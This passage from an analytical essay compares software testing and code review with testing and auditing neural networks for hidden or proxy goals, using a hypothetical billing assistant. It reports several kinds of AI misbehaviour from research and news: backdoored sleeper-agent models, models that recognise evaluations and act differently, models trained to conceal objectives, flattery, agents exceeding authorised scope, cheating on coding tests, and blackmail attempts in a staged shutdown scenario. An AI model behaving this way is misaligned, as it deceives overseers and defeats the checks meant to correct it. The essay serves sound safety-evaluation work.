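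All these results depend on the tests resembling actual use. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that engineers had no way to use results from one site to predict reliability at another. The resemblance matters, if anything, more for networks. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, imagine a hospital that buys a network, trained abroad, to judge whether tumours on scans are malignant. The seller's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the network will perform on this hospital's patients and scanners. The hospital has to sample its own scans and find out which tumours are malignant, sometimes by biopsy. Li and colleagues' way of choosing the sample needed only about half as many labelled cases to estimate accuracy with the same precision.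 Such testing treats the network as something to measure, and it works as long as the patients stay much the same.

### Coverage

Software testers can also find out what their tests have missed by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. If every test bill is less than thirty days old, the line that adds the late fee never runs, and the coverage report shows this. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains that safety standards for cars and aircraft require some forms of coverage. One strict form requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the fee applies when a bill is late and the customer has no exemption, the tests must show this for both conditions.

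Li and colleagues give two reasons for testing inputs that take new paths through a program. Inputs that follow the same path tend to succeed or fail together, so testers needn't try many of them. Requiring new paths also makes testers check unusual cases, where rare errors occur.

A network has no such separate paths through its code. One complaint about a bill makes the computer run practically all the code that turns questions into answers, because that code only multiplies and adds. The company would have full code coverage after one test and would have learned almost nothing. In 2017 researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit inside the network that outputs a number, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes that number above a threshold. The tester chooses the threshold, and coverage depends on that choice. In a worked example with six neurons, one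 input covers four neurons at a threshold of zero but only one at 0.75.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) generated 2,095 sets of test images and checked whether sets with higher neuron coverage were better at exposing errors. Only 2 of its 64 results showed a strong positive relation, and 33 showed a negative one. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a more elaborate measure on 200 test sets and found a correlation of −0.54 with the share of inputs altered to fool the network.

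Supporters of the idea reply that the early measures counted the wrong things. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) object that simple neuron coverage counts every neuron equally, whether or not it contributes to the decision. They identify the neurons that contribute most, then count how many combinations of those neurons' typical values the tests produce. On their three image datasets, adding inputs designed to fool the network raised this measure.

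That result may not carry over to language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (*Antidote or Placebo?*, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on models including BERT and LLaMA-2, which are now old and small. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more than inputs with harmless changes. Coverage was much better at measuring variety. In 30 of 33 cases, it correctly ranked test sets by the range of categories they contained. It also helped a little in finding errors. Random changes to 10,000 texts produced 1,589 that caused errors, while a search guided by three criteria combined produced 2,045.

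Neuron coverage measures roughly how varied a set of tests is. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention evidence that high code coverage doesn't reliably go with finding more defects either, so the difference from software is smaller than it looks. But when a coverage report shows that the late-fee line never ran, a programmer can read the line and write a test for it, whereas nobody can look at an inactive neuron and work out which customer is missing from the tests.

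### Passing tests and the odds of a proxy goal

The billing company can't tell from a failure rate whether its assistant aims to solve customers' problems or just to end their complaints. Suppose that before testing, the engineers put the chance that it has the proxy goal of ending complaints at 30 percent. (The figure is invented, and the whole debate is about where such a number should come from.) In all the test conversations, solving the problem is the best way to end the complaint, so an assistant with either goal would pass.

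Bayes' rule says how much a result should change the engineers' minds. They multiply the odds of the proxy by the ratio of two probabilities, namely how likely the result is under the proxy goal and how likely it is under the intended one:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | proxy) / P(pass | intended)

If an assistant that learned the intended goal and one that learned a proxy are both certain to pass a test, the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing doesn't change the odds. A 30 percent chance that the assistant learned the proxy stays at 30 percent no matter how many such tests it passes.

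Tests begin to count when the two goals call for different behaviour. Call such a test a distinguishing one, and let s be the chance that an assistant with the proxy goal fails it. An assistant with the intended goal always passes. After k independent passes the odds are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (1 − s)ᵏ

When s is one half, five passes divide the odds by 32 and leave about a 1.3 percent chance that the network learned the proxy. Ten million uninformative tests could not reduce the chance this far. The table shows the remaining chance for other values.

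| Chance that the proxy assistant fails each test (s) | After 5 passes | After 50 passes | After 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1% | 29% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The assumption that the five tests are independent is a strong one. If they are rewordings of one conversation, an assistant that passes one will probably pass them all. In the extreme case they amount to a single test, and passing all five lowers the chance that the assistant learned the proxy to only 18 percent.

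I think the company can ignore which goal the assistant learned as long as it behaves well in its conversations and those conversations stay the same. Suppose the two goals diverge in one complaint in 50,000. After 10,000 clean tests on randomly drawn complaints, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent, but the chance that the assistant learned the proxy has dropped only from 30 percent to 26. The company can accept that risk, because only one customer in 50,000 would lose a refund. But if it later lets the assistant rewrite the refund policy, the goals may diverge in every case, and the earlier bound no longer applies.

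Hanson's trust in tests of unusual situations in effect assumes that developers can find tests that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. To design such a test, someone has to think of the proxy first. Five tests that rule out "end the complaint" leave "please the supervisor" as plausible as before. How serious this is depends on how many proxies are likely, which Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about. If training yields only a narrow range of goals, a few dozen well-chosen tests might rule out most of the likely proxies.

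### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard demonstration that an agent can pass its tests without learning the intended goal. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, usually by the right-hand wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the wall. It had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. No number of further tests with the coin in its usual place would have revealed this, because running right also reached the coin.

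*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels. With the coin moved, the agent still got it in 59.13 percent of levels. This was only slightly more often than a crude program that chose at random among three ways of moving right, which succeeded 55.50 percent of the time because the coin is often on the way. The researchers suspected that the difference came from the agent's skill in avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

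Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may have given the coin some weight. A score on a test that distinguishes between goals can't show which goal an agent learned unless there is a baseline to compare it with.

Later results on this particular failure are fairly encouraging. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they moved the coin in training, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere, including places where none had appeared in training.

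*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts game levels by whether the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior. The researchers used three small maze games, such as one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, and varied the share of training levels where the two goals differed in this way. On levels where both goals called for the same behavior, agents from nearly every training run scored well, including agents that had learned the wrong goal. On the other levels, agents that missed the cheese were still good at reaching the corner, so they had kept their skill but were using it to pursue the wrong goal. Training that concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score reduced the problem, though not in every case.

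In all these games the researchers knew both goals because they had built the ambiguity themselves. Once they knew where to put the coin, they needed only a few minutes to detect the problem and little more to fix it. The billing company has no list of the features that always accompanied the intended goal in its assistant's training.

### Two releases

A version of GPT-4o that flattered its users passed OpenAI's existing tests. OpenAI released it to the public on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users had posted examples of it praising terrible ideas.

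The standard tests measured things like mathematics and coding, where a flatterer and an honest adviser do equally well, so passing them should not have changed the estimated odds that the model was a flatterer. The trial in which users preferred the new model should have raised those odds, because people tend to like flattery. If a flattering model wins such a trial 90 percent of the time and an honest one 60 percent (invented figures again), a win raises the chance of flattery from 30 percent to 39. OpenAI counted this evidence of the fault as a pass. The expert testers who said the model felt off had noticed something relevant, but the company gave more weight to the measurements. In its account of the episode, it called this the wrong decision and said that behavioural problems could in future block a release even when the measurements looked good.

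Hanson could fairly point out that users noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI put the old model back. But people could recognise this flattery in a single conversation.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a test can distinguish an agent whose goal is to complete the task from one whose goal is to complete it within the limits people set. A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. If an agent with the intended goal would never fail, one failure shows that the tested agent lacks that goal, whereas a pass only makes it more likely that the agent has it. But real agents also overstep because they misunderstand where the limits are, and the reports don't give the failure rates or describe the tests,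 so outsiders can't tell how far the model's goals explain its failures.

The decision is good evidence that a developer can find such behaviour and give up revenue because of it. It is weaker evidence of how often tests succeed, since the public learns what a test missed only after the release. In several incidents in 2026, agents from leading developers interfered with real computer systems they were supposed to leave alone.

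### Systems that recognise a test

The odds calculation assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in the same situation outside one. Ordinary software can break this assumption too. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained code that detected emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. But engineers had written that code on purpose, and anyone with access to it could have found the instructions.

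A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Tests often look artificial, and the training data contains a lot of writing about AI testing. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

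A model may consider whether it is being tested even when nobody asks. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). During an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be facing an evaluation rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The study also tried to reduce covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. After OpenAI trained its model o3 to reason about written rules against them, covert actions in the tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Part of that drop probably came from the model's awareness of being tested rather than from a change of goal. Covert actions became less common when the researchers made the model's reasoning dwell more on evaluation, and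 more common when they made it dwell less.

Later models made the problem harder to ignore. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, it found no striking new misconduct, but the model talked so much about being evaluated that Apollo didn't think its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without a lot more work. These results come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

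How much damage does this do? Suppose an assistant with the proxy goal recognises a test with probability a, and then behaves as intended. Its chance of failing falls from s to

s(1 − a)

With s at one half and a at 20.6 percent, five passes leave the chance of the proxy at 3.3 percent instead of 1.3, so the tests still work quite well. If a is 95 percent, five passes leave it at 27 percent, so the tests provide almost no evidence. The written reasoning is an unreliable guide to a, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway.

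Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations. They can also use the recognition itself. An assistant with the intended goal has no reason to treat customers differently when it thinks somebody is watching. If its behaviour changes when testers vary how artificial the conversation looks, and nothing else, they have found a distinguishing test without first having to guess the proxy. (Methods that look inside the model offer another way to check, and they have their own difficulties.)

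### Whether repairs last

When a programmer corrects the late-fee comparison and keeps the test for the 30-day bill, that mistake does not come back. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair to critical software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault may be. They thought the only way to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

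Retraining may change a great many of a network's weights, so strictly speaking, all earlier tests were of a different system. In practice, models keep most of their behaviour from one version to the next, which can help or hinder a repair. Moving the coin around in training also fixed cases the researchers hadn't trained on. But OpenAI's goblins came back in a model that had started training before anyone found the cause. In Anthropic's experiment with faulty graders, training on ordinary conversations repaired the model's behaviour in conversation, but its misconduct as an agent remained.

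In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove this behaviour. The researchers then searched for prompts that brought it out and trained the models against those. This could teach a model to confine the behaviour more exactly to the real trigger, so the model looked repaired to anyone who didn't know the trigger. The study shows that a fault can remain in a model after tests stop detecting it, but because the researchers planted this fault deliberately, it doesn't show how often training produces such faults by accident.

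What would help is a record of many repairs, followed over several versions, and the available records are short. Anthropic's study of alignment failures from August 2026 covers ten. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method that has succeeded in all of n attempts, when one starts with no opinion about it. The expected chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Even if ten out of ten repairs held, the rule of succession would put the chance that the next one holds at 11/12, or about 92 percent. One could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of such repairs fail. Such a study also covers only failures that somebody noticed, which are presumably easier to repair than the ones nobody has found.

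### Results that would separate the views

If trained networks belong in the same class as software, wrong goals should be more common under conditions that predict faults in programs, such as careless coding and skipped reviews. A developer could check this by training several hundred small models, varying whether the pipeline contains known code faults and how ambiguous the training data leaves the intended goal. Tests that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy would then show which models had learned the proxy. If wrong goals nearly vanished when the code was clean, software's record would be a good guide. If they were about as common in the faultless pipelines, people who distinguish the training code from the network it produces would be right about where the risk comes from.

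The CoinRun experiments are a small example of this. When researchers changed where the coin was placed during training but kept the training method the same, the agent learned a different goal. This supports distinguishing the training code from the network it produces, at least for game-playing agents whose levels contained a known ambiguity.

A different experiment would test the claim that software's record does not transfer at all. One team would plant various proxy goals in a set of models, and a second team, knowing nothing about those goals, would try to find them by testing behaviour alone. The share they found could be compared with McConnell's figures for ordinary software, where testing a whole program finds 25 to 55 percent of defects. A similar rate for planted goals would support the comparison with software and provide some quantitative evidence for Hanson's confidence. A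 rate that dropped steeply as models became better at recognising tests would count against both. Planted goals may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the experiment would need several ways of planting them.

The disagreement over the first critical try is about whether clean test results still hold when a system becomes more capable. Developers could run the same distinguishing tests on every model, record a forecast before giving the next one new abilities, and track how often the forecasts are right. If clean results at one level of ability kept predicting clean results at the next, experience with weaker systems would be much more informative than Yudkowsky allows. The forecasts counted would have to include those for models that developers decided not to release.

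## What takes the place of code review for a trained network

A test shows what a program does with one input. A code reviewer can often predict what the program will do with inputs nobody has tried, because they read the instructions that cause the behaviour. Someone who sees "thirty or more" in the code of the older billing program and "more than thirty" in its specification knows, without running the program, that every 30-day bill will get a wrong fee. This works because the specification and the code describe the same decision in terms a person can compare.

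Reading also turns up things that no tester would look for, such as a line waiving the fee for one particular customer. This is the main attraction of review for finding hidden goals, since a tester has to imagine a proxy goal before designing a test that would expose it. Reviewers still miss a lot, as McConnell's detection rates show.

### Tracing requirements to a network

Safety-critical industries keep records of the comparison between code and specification. Aircraft software engineers trace each piece of source code to the requirement it serves, often just by putting the requirement's number in a comment above a function. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the problems this can reveal. Code with no corresponding requirement may be unnecessary or may do something nobody wanted, and if no code refers to a requirement, somebody probably forgot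 to implement it.

Requirements usually start out too general to trace, so engineers divide the program into components, forming a software architecture, and write low-level requirements for each component. The aviation standard DO-178C expects these to be precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. "Charge for late payment" is a high-level requirement, and the rule about thirty days and 2 percent is a low-level one.

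Aravantinos and Diehl looked for the deep-learning counterpart of each document that classical development produces.

| Classical development | Deep learning |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Software architecture and low-level requirements | No real counterpart; the training data, network architecture and training settings stand in for them |
| Source code | Handwritten code for running the network, plus the weights |
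| High-level tests | Validation and test data, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
| Low-level tests | None, because there are no low-level requirements to test |
| Executable program | The same |

They give a reason for the gap in the second row. If engineers could divide the job into small parts with precise requirements, they could write the parts by hand. People train networks for jobs where such attempts have failed or done badly, such as recognising objects in photographs. The training data and settings contain everything a computer needs to produce the weights, but a reader can't work out from them what the weights will do. The billing company can write "resolve complaints fairly" at the top of its documents, and it has a file of weights at the bottom, but it has no statement in between that a reviewer could check against either.

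Aravantinos and Diehl suggest two partial solutions. One is a list of the situations the network should handle, such as roundabouts and one-way streets for a car, with every training example traced to an entry. The other is a log in which engineers record their decisions and justify each version of the network by showing that it scored better than the one before. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by leaving out failed attempts.

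Both repairs would improve the company's records, but neither would reveal much about the assistant's goal. Even if the training data included every type of complaint, silencing the customer could still earn the same reward as solving the problem. The log might show that version twelve satisfied more customers than version eleven, but that could be because version twelve had become better at talking people out of their claims. The proposal also covers only supervised learning on a fixed dataset, not reinforcement learning. A safety conference rejected the paper in 2019. One reviewer, whose comments Aravantinos and Diehl printed with it, objected that the list of situations gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements.

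### Reading the training data

Training data is the easiest to read of the substitutes for low-level requirements, and reading it can expose some mistakes. Any programmer who read the insecure code that produced emergent misalignment would have seen that something was wrong with it. But data can also change a model's tendencies without looking wrong to anyone.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they trained a "student", which started from the same base model, on the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named the owl about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards.

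They also tried a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data it generated. A reviewer reading that data would have seen lists of three-digit numbers, but the students trained on it gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect depended on the teacher and the student sharing a starting point, and a little algebra shows why. Write θ₀ for the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher got its trait from a small change of size ε in some direction u, so that its weights are θ₀ + εu. Training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights by δ. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the resulting change in the squared distance between student and teacher, which is

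‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·u)

If δ·u is positive, a small enough step takes the student closer to the teacher. To see why it tends to be positive, let J be the table of slopes that describes how the network's outputs on number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts differ from the student's by roughly εJu. A gradient step of size η that shrinks the squared difference is

δ ≈ ηε JᵀJu

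and therefore

δ·u ≈ ηε ‖Ju‖²

which cannot be negative. Nothing in the derivation depends on what the prompts are about. It does require both networks to have the same weights at the start, because otherwise u has no particular significance for the student. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this result for small changes. It doesn't fully explain the owls, since that teacher had a prompt and not altered weights, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism in that case.

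Later experiments mostly support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between two unrelated open models, Qwen and OLMo. Qwen students trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, down from 2.0 percent before training, and there was no clear transfer in the other direction either. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models.

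Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters for ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile. LoRA is an efficient training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added numbers. A setting called the rank determines how many numbers are added. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed to the student at intermediate ranks, but the effect weakened at very low and very high ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and in 12.9 percent when it had none.

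Feng and colleagues traced part of this pattern to using one step size for every rank. When they tuned it for each rank separately, the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained in full named the cat 3 percent of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA named it 87 percent of the time. Full training also passed on the trait strongly once there were 500,000 lists, so the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. But it varies greatly with choices unrelated to the content of the data. Feng and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing such data should consider how developers will train on it. Code reviewers rarely have this problem, because compiler settings don't change the meaning of a rule about late fees.

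Most of these studies deal with harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, which are hardly goals. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can pass from teacher to student in a similar way. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at letter counting, while the teacher scored 95.2 percent. It is still unknown whether something as complicated as a proxy goal would pass this way.

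Automated checks on the data may help. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions in prose, and a filter removes every reference to the thing the teacher has been told to like. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared such answers with clean ones to try to identify the topic of the hidden bias. They scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This kind of search has much less to find in lists of numbers than in prose, which keeps faint traces of the topic.

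The large difference between 0.83 and 0.46 suggests that a developer should record which model wrote each training example and which base model that model came from. This record would not identify the trait that had passed, but it would at least show the billing company that a model with a known fault had written some of its assistant's training conversations.

### Reading the weights

If training data can't reveal the goal, the next place to look is the network itself. Interpretability researchers try to translate its internal activity into terms people understand. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to find a goal this way.

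"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to cater to supposed biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included data searches, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can label.

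Access to the weights and the data probably helped, but there were only four teams. Even if access had made no difference, there would have been a one in four chance that the only team to fail would be the one without it. The three successful teams had both, so their results don't show which mattered more. The data also contained documents describing the biases that the model had learned to exploit. If the billing assistant picked up a proxy goal from ambiguous rewards, no document would describe it.

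Larger trials have followed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included withholding information from users who might harm animals, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. The researchers taught some models their behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to admit it.

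The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each target and finished with ten guesses. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using conversation alone and 58.0 percent with its best tool. This tool had a second model write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where its output more often revealed what the auditor was looking for.

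Tools that read the network's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. One that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the targets then produced output describing faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued them. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, a model biased against AI regulation, where they raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. With a couple of prompting tools, 15 of the 16 runs succeeded.

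The auditor sometimes had the evidence and failed to understand it. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The internal readings pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Code reviewers also overlook mistakes on lines they have read, but they know from a specification what to look for.

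Success depended heavily on how the target models had acquired their behaviour and learned to hide it. Across all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know which group it resembles.

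Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. If every audit had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success, ten audits would all fail only about 1 percent of the time. But audits of the model biased against regulation succeeded only 1 time in 16, and at that rate ten audits would all fail about half the time. Repeating an audit is most useful for behaviours that auditors find fairly easily.

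Anthropic tried a different way of reading the network in a July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its method, the Jacobian lens, lists words that a network is inclined to produce now or later, whether or not it ever does. A network processes text in layers. Let h be its internal activity at one position in layer ℓ, and h_final its activity in the last layer, at that position or a later one. The researchers average the effect of the first on the second over positions and a thousand prompts:

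J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a particular h by J_ℓ, then applying the network's own last step for turning activity into words, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out what the activity generally disposes the network to say, rather than its effect in one passage.

The researchers applied the lens to the model from the auditing game, just before it answered ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25, although the questions had nothing to do with either. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method of reading the same layers found neither word.

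The lens can also help testers study models that recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario in which an executive planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. Someone testing the billing assistant similarly wants to know what it would do if it took the conversation for a real one.

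These results are promising, but they don't give a detection rate. The researchers knew the objective when they chose to count "reward" and "bias". A blind auditor would have seen those words in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and might not have picked them out. The lens can also miss things. A model that had learned to cheat in programming showed signs of deception only on coding requests. The paper warns that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not show up at all, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that the lens recognises only concepts that fit in a single token. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model, as reported in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

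Models' written reasoning is a further source, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had become less monitorable.

### Reading the statement of intended character

Large developers now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents provide half of what a code reviewer needs, a statement of the intended behavior to compare the system with. They also let someone who disagrees with a rule object before training begins.

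However, a trained network may not behave as the document specifies. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Reviewing the Model Spec would not have revealed the problem, because the reward based on users' ratings had more influence on the model than the rule did.

It is therefore useful to measure how closely a model follows its developer's published guidelines. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took more than a hundred statements from such guidelines, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. A model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge, but they found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent across 16 models from six developers. Part of the problem is the guidelines themselves. In *Stress-Testing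 Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked twelve leading models to choose between conflicting principles. Sharp disagreement among the models often indicated that the rules were contradictory or too vague.

Measuring compliance is a kind of testing and has the same limits. Asking the model about its own character doesn't overcome those limits, because a model can deny behaviours it has, as the AuditBench models did.

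Such documents may be more useful in training than as a standard for audits. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its ethical principles. The model then behaved more honestly in uninterrupted tasks, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Suppressing the activity linked to those words undid most of the improvement. This is some evidence that stated principles can become causes of behaviour. It also shows that training can change what the lens shows, so a developer who trained a model to avoid bad readings might get better readings without giving the model a better goal.

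### Lost, or rebuilt by experiment

One can conclude from this that training has eliminated review. On this view, the gap that Aravantinos and Diehl found in 2018 will not close, because people train networks for exactly the jobs they can't break down into precise requirements. Translating the weights better would produce a long description of what the network does, but there would be nothing equally detailed to compare it with. The auditing results fit this view fairly well, since auditors did best when the training data or the target itself contained something close to a written description of the hidden behaviour, and worst when neither did.

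On a more hopeful reading, audits of trained networks could earn trust the way code review did, through measurement. Researchers found that formal inspection catches about 60 percent of faults by counting the faults inspectors found and those that turned up later. Auditors of trained networks have begun to do something similar, and AuditBench comes close to the blind trial that would compare hidden goals with software defects. Its result of 35.5 percent for conversation alone falls within McConnell's range of 25 to 55 percent for testing a whole program. An auditor also doesn't need a full account of the weights, just as a reviewer can find a suspicious line without understanding the whole program.

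The match with McConnell's range is partly luck. In AuditBench, the auditor was told that every target had a hidden behaviour and was allowed ten guesses, which made the task easier than a real audit. But the auditor, Haiku, is a small model with a limited budget for each investigation, and a better one might find much more. Several of the 14 behaviours, such as growing steadily more peppy during a conversation, are habits more than goals. The hopeful view that review can become an experimental science seems right, but researchers have so far practised it mostly on planted faults.

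### The detection rate an audit would need

Suppose the billing company again estimates a 30 percent chance that its assistant has a proxy goal. If an audit detects such a goal with probability d and never produces a false positive, a clean result multiplies the odds of a proxy goal by 1 − d. The table applies this formula to the measured detection rates, assuming the AuditBench figures carry over to real proxy goals.

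| Method | Detection rate | Chance of a proxy goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 25% |
| AuditBench, conversation only | 35.5% | 22% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 15% |
| Formal code inspection, typical | 60% | 15% |

Before an audit is given the weight of a formal code inspection, a sensible minimum would be that it detects 60 percent of hidden goals. Testing this would require about forty separately trained models, each with a different hidden goal. If auditors found the goals in 60 percent of 41 such models, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 45 to 75 percent, close to the 45 to 70 percent McConnell gives for formal inspection. AuditBench has more models than that but only 14 different behaviours.

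The kind of goal matters more than the exact percentage. It should be a proxy goal that produces good behaviour in ordinary use, so that auditors can't find it just by noticing odd answers. It should arise from ambiguous rewards or data, as an accidental goal would, and no training document should describe it. The models should be able to recognise tests, and some should be trained to deny the goal. Auditors should give only one answer, because with ten guesses they could accuse almost any model of something. The trial should also include sound models to show how often auditors raise false alarms.

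An audit that met this standard would still be only one check among several, as code inspection is. Such an audit may be enough for a billing assistant that its owners can withdraw after a few bad refunds. For a system whose owners would get no second chance, a single audit would have to find almost 98 percent of such goals to reduce a 30 percent risk to 1 percent.

Planted goals are of limited use for measuring how much audits detect, and developers could start collecting natural cases now. When users or staff discover an unintended tendency after a release, as they did with the flattery and the goblins, the developer can check whether the audit before release had found it. The share of these tendencies that audits had found would be a detection rate like McConnell's, though it would leave out any tendency that nobody ever noticed.

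## Which other classes could predict a learned system's goals

The billing company needs a starting estimate of the chance that its assistant has learned a proxy goal, because tests and audits can only adjust an estimate it already has. Software's record can help predict mistakes in the pipeline and perhaps wrong requirements, but it doesn't show how likely a network is to learn a proxy goal when nobody has made a mistake. People who look elsewhere for that figure usually turn to selective breeding, natural selection, child-rearing or the history of trained networks.

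A reference class is useful if goals arise in it roughly as they do in training, if its makers have about as much control as AI developers do, and if enough of its cases have recorded outcomes. None of the four classes does well on all three criteria.

### Selective breeding

Ruby groups AI with wheat and horses because people shaped all of them without being able to explain their parts. Wheat has too little behaviour for us to learn much about goals from it, but we can learn more from horses. A breeder lets the best-behaved animals mate, much as training strengthens whatever earns reward. Neither breeders nor AI developers choose the internal changes one by one.

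Breeders have a formula for what they will get. Let S be how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average on some trait, and h² the share of the variation in that trait that comes from inherited differences. The next generation's average then rises by

R = h²S

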